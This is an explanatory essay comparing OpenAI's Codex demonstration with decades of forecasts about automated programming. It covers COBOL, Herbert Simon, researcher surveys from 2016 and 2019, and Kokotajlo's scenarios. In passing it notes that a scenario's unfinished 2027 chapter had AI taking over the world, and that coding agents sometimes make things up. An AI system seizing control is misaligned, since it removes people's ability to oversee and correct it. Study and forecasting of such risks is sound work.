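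Programmers still had work to do. *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, 2026) describes how the programmer Perry Metzger and a business partner used the Codex agent to build an online word processor in two days. Metzger estimated that it would have taken them at least two months by hand. They still had to design the software, watch for mistakes and find ways to test the code. "Now, I supervise them as they do the work," Metzger said. A speaker at the agent's launch had likewise said that she now spent much of her time reviewing code instead of writing it.

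Beginners benefited too. Metz mentions lawyers, photographers and school principals who used English prompts to make apps for organising laundry or sending emergency texts. Fast Company reports that more than half a million people were using the Codex agent through ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, and that OpenAI believed many of them were not programmers. The promise Brockman made to Axios had largely come true for small personal programs.

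Larger programs were harder to get right. Metz describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the technologist Matt Schlicht built with an AI tool. Within days of its launch, security experts found a hole that had exposed the private information of thousands of people. Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University found that code generators sped up development in the short term but could lower code quality, which tends to slow a project later. Many programmers and AI researchers dismissed the studies for not covering the newest systems. That objection is reasonable, given how fast the tools were improving, but it doesn't show that the newer tools had fixed the problem.

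Unlike people who use AI to write legal advice, for example, programmers can check the result by running it. In a New York Times Magazine article quoted by Willison (2026), Clive Thompson gives this as a reason why developers can let AI agents write code even though the agents sometimes make things up. Tests catch many of the errors, provided that someone has thought of the right tests.

Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for the Codex agent, told Sequoia Capital that he expected the number of professional developers to go "way up", because easier programming would create demand for software tailored to one person or team. He recalled a statistic that engineers spend about 35% of their time coding. If so, an engineer who no longer had to spend time coding could do about one and a half times as much work, assuming their other duties took as long as before.

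Metz's 2026 article draws on interviews with more than 50 researchers, programmers and other experts, who agreed less about employment. Most predicted that code generators would replace today's junior programmers, but they disagreed about whether the tools would seriously harm the job market for programmers overall. Grady Booch, a former chief scientist for software engineering at IBM Research, expected more work for people who were already skilled.

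## How the demonstration compared with earlier forecasts

People had been predicting automated programming for about sixty years before the livestream. Some meant that a computer would write short programs, others that it would build whole applications, and others that it would replace programmers. On the livestream, Codex wrote short programs. The presenters combined several of them into one small application, the boulder game, and did the rest of a programmer's job themselves.

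### Predictions from the 1960s

A committee designed the programming language COBOL in 1959 and 1960. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a history of predictions that programming would end, reports that the committee wanted the language to "make maximal use of English" and to suit inexperienced people. According to the history, each time someone predicts the end of programming, one kind of programming fades and the number of people who program goes up.

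COBOL's designers "agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program", and more people did program, so COBOL is an odd example of a failed prediction. Brockman and Partovi predicted much the same for Codex. The pattern of failed predictions is also limited as evidence about Codex, because a COBOL programmer still had to write out every step.

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, went further in the 1960s. The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes him as writing that programming as an occupation was far more likely to "become extinct" than to become all-powerful, and that computers would increasingly program themselves. Ng quotes this to argue against telling people not to learn to code. He thinks the move from punch cards to keyboards in that decade made programming easier, so it was a better time to start.

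Simon only compared two outcomes in that sentence and gave no date for either, but he did date a broader prediction in a 1960 paper. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses that paper at length. Simon expected that in "much less than twenty-five years", so well before 1985, machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation. Those functions would include programming, and machines could not perform them all by then.

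The 1960 paper also contains a better argument, about why people might keep jobs that a machine can do. Simon imagined computers that were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Organisations would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computers were better at both. The outcome depends on where the machine's advantage is largest, which economists call comparative advantage. Langlois thinks this part of the paper has held up remarkably well.

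The same reasoning applies to programmers. If AI is much faster than people at writing code but only a little faster at working out what a customer wants, people will spend more time with customers. So even if AI becomes able to write programs, as forecast, it may not replace programmers.

### What researchers expected in 2016

A survey in May and June 2016 produced a much more precise forecast. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning, and 352 (21%) responded. People with strong views might have been more likely to reply, so the team compared respondents with a sample of those who hadn't replied. The two groups differed only slightly in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, but the team couldn't compare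 their opinions.

The survey covered 32 milestones, and a random subset of at least 24 respondents considered each one. For the milestone closest to Codex, 36 people estimated when AI would be able to "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". The system had to write the sorting code, not just sort a list, and it would receive only a definition of a sorted list and a few worked examples of quicksort sorting lists.

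The median estimate was 8.2 years, or about August 2024. Codex appeared a little over five years after the survey, so if it met the milestone, it did so three years early.

That date is less exact than it looks. Some respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible by set dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the point where the average reached 50%.

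The raw answers appear in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a follow-up study by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022). Of the 17 people who answered in years, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of success after 10 years, in 2026, and at least a quarter expected it within five years. The other 19 estimated the chance of success within 10 years, and their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 50%. Codex would have surprised most, but not all, of these researchers.

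### Whether Codex met the milestone

In the 2016 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI could therefore meet this definition without running the exact test, provided it could have passed within a year.

Codex clearly met part of the description, since it wrote Python and solved many short problems on HumanEval and in the introductory programming exams. Quicksort is also a standard textbook algorithm, so the public code Codex trained on must have contained many versions of it.

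There is less evidence that Codex's code was concise, efficient and readable. A clumsy function can still pass HumanEval's tests. The presenters were able to read and correct the Python that Codex wrote, but those programs were only a few lines long. This may not matter much for quicksort, because a model that reproduced the usual textbook version would write decent code.

The restriction to two inputs is harder to meet. Quicksort picks one item from a list, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, and then does the same to each side. With the list 3, 1, 4, 2, it might pick 3 and put 1 and 2 before it and 4 after it. Someone who had never heard of quicksort would have to work out this procedure from a few such examples and then write code for it.

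Codex was weak at related tasks, such as the unscrambling problem on HumanEval and the exam questions that required inferring a pattern from examples.

Codex had seen quicksort in training, so it might have recognised the algorithm instead of working it out. Whether this would still meet the milestone depends on how the word "only" in its description is read. It could restrict just what the user supplies, in which case a trained model can use whatever it has learned, or it could also exclude earlier training on quicksort, in which case Codex could not have met the milestone. Grace and colleagues specified what the system could train on for some other milestones, but not for this one.

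The more natural reading is that the user supplies only those two things. On that reading, the milestone was probably feasible by August 2021, and most respondents had predicted too late a date. On the stricter reading, no test of Codex shows that the milestone was feasible by then.

### The same question in 2019

Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers nearly the same Python question, mostly in September and October 2019. This time they asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", a stricter condition because a lab has to actually do it.

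Eleven people answered in years, and their median estimate for when the odds would be even was again 10 years, or 2029. Another 23 gave probabilities, with medians of 8% within one year, 40% within five and 70% within ten, which implies even odds between 2024 and 2029. If Codex counts as what they were forecasting, it was early by this forecast too, because it arrived less than two years after most of them answered.

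The follow-up study lists only two milestones from the 2016 survey as achieved by the start of 2022, winning at poker and beating professional game testers at Atari games. The Python milestone is not on the list. Zhang and colleagues suspected that recent language models could already meet some of the other milestones, such as writing a good history essay, but they knew of nobody who had tested the models on those exact tasks.

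Both of the achieved milestones came early. The 2016 respondents put even odds on AI reaching the poker milestone by mid-2021 and the Atari milestone by late 2033. AI systems reached them in 2019 and 2020, respectively. This doesn't show that the respondents were too pessimistic in general. A few years into a long-range forecast, most of the milestones already reached will have come early, because the late ones haven't happened yet.

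A fairer test is to compare the number of milestones reached with the number forecast. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two were reached, or three if Python is counted. One that was not reached was beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, which the 2016 respondents had expected to be among the first.

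### Writing a program and replacing a researcher

The 2016 survey had no question about replacing programmers. The closest occupation it covered was AI researcher, which usually involves programming but also includes choosing research questions, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

Respondents expected the automation of AI research to be roughly 10 to 15 times as far off as the Python milestone. The median estimate was 80 years among those who had done their undergraduate studies in Europe, 109 years for Asia and about 124 years for North America, which gives dates between 2096 and 2140. Most respondents could therefore have accepted that Codex met the Python milestone early and still thought their own jobs were safe for the rest of their lives.

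These dates are hard to take literally because they conflict with another answer in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Those tasks include AI research. For the automation of every occupation, the combined forecast was 122 years. The two questions are logically very similar, so a large part of the gap seems to come from the wording.

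The survey also had no milestone for the intermediate stage of building a complete application from a description, which OpenAI was trying to demonstrate with the boulder game.

### A scenario from four days before

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote about building applications in *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He published it on 6 August 2021, four days before the livestream.

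Programming has only a small part in *What 2026 looks like*. In the 2022 chapter, people dream of AI assistants with skills that include web development. The sample request is "Build me a personal website, the sort that professors have", and the user gives the assistant access to files for the content. Such assistants aren't very useful in 2022, and most new AI apps still don't work in 2023. Some begin to work in 2024, but assistants don't "finally work for various serious economic tasks" until 2026.

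The greeting page from the livestream fell well short of a personal website made from someone's own files, so the demonstration didn't put Kokotajlo's timetable in doubt. The timetable turned out to be about right, or slightly slow. OpenAI launched the Codex agent in 2025, and by early 2026 non-programmers were making small apps for themselves.

Kokotajlo paid much more attention to chatbots and propaganda than to code, though, and the story contains no specific prediction about programmers' jobs. In a later comment, Kokotajlo warned against reading it as a forecast of slow, manageable change, explaining that the unfinished 2027 chapter had AI taking over the world. Respondents to the 2016 and 2019 surveys, which defined human-level AI somewhat differently, gave it even odds of arriving by around 2060. Kokotajlo's median estimate in 2021 for AI reaching roughly that level was about 2029.

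Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of the 2021 scenario that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as the scenario predicted. The post announced Kokotajlo's next scenario, which was a reason to be generous about the earlier one. It also praises the 2021 scenario as a whole, and little of that scenario is about code.

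### What nobody was supposed to have expected

In September 2021, Brockman told The New York Times that AI was not developing as anyone had expected. The 2016 survey gives this some support. Respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee in 5.6 years, well before it could write quicksort in Python. By the start of 2022, AI had not reached the laundry milestone, but Codex was writing short Python programs for anyone with access.

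The method was unexpected too. Another milestone in the survey was learning to sort very long lists of numbers, and its description refers to research on neural networks that learn to carry out an algorithm themselves. Sutskever and Zaremba had each co-written some of that research in 2015. Six years later, they presented Codex, which had instead learned to write algorithms as code by training on other people's code.

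At least one forecaster, Simon, thought that machines would match the brain's problem-solving before they matched the body. In the 1960 paper, he wrote, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs." He expected machines to match human problem-solving within about ten years, which was far too soon, but they did write short programs before they could do laundry.

### Forecasts made since the launch

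Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, came out in April 2025 and made a much bolder prediction about programming. AI 2027 predicted that AI would fully automate coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. In this scenario, AI replaces programmers, at least in AI research, rather than just writing programs for them.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in a July update. Continuing at 65% would move the scenario's 2027 events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They were grading their own work, but the result was unflattering enough to be credible. Even the delayed dates are about seventy years earlier than the earliest regional median for replacing AI researchers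 in the 2016 survey.

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress in general with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

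In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Many readers accused Todd of repeating company hype, but the article's figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 also turned out to be too low.

Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, and only slightly. Todd suggests that someone who took their six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is some reason to take their near-term predictions seriously, but it doesn't vindicate what OpenAI's leaders said at the launch. Altman gave no date for his hope of doing without programming languages, so it can't be scored as a forecast.
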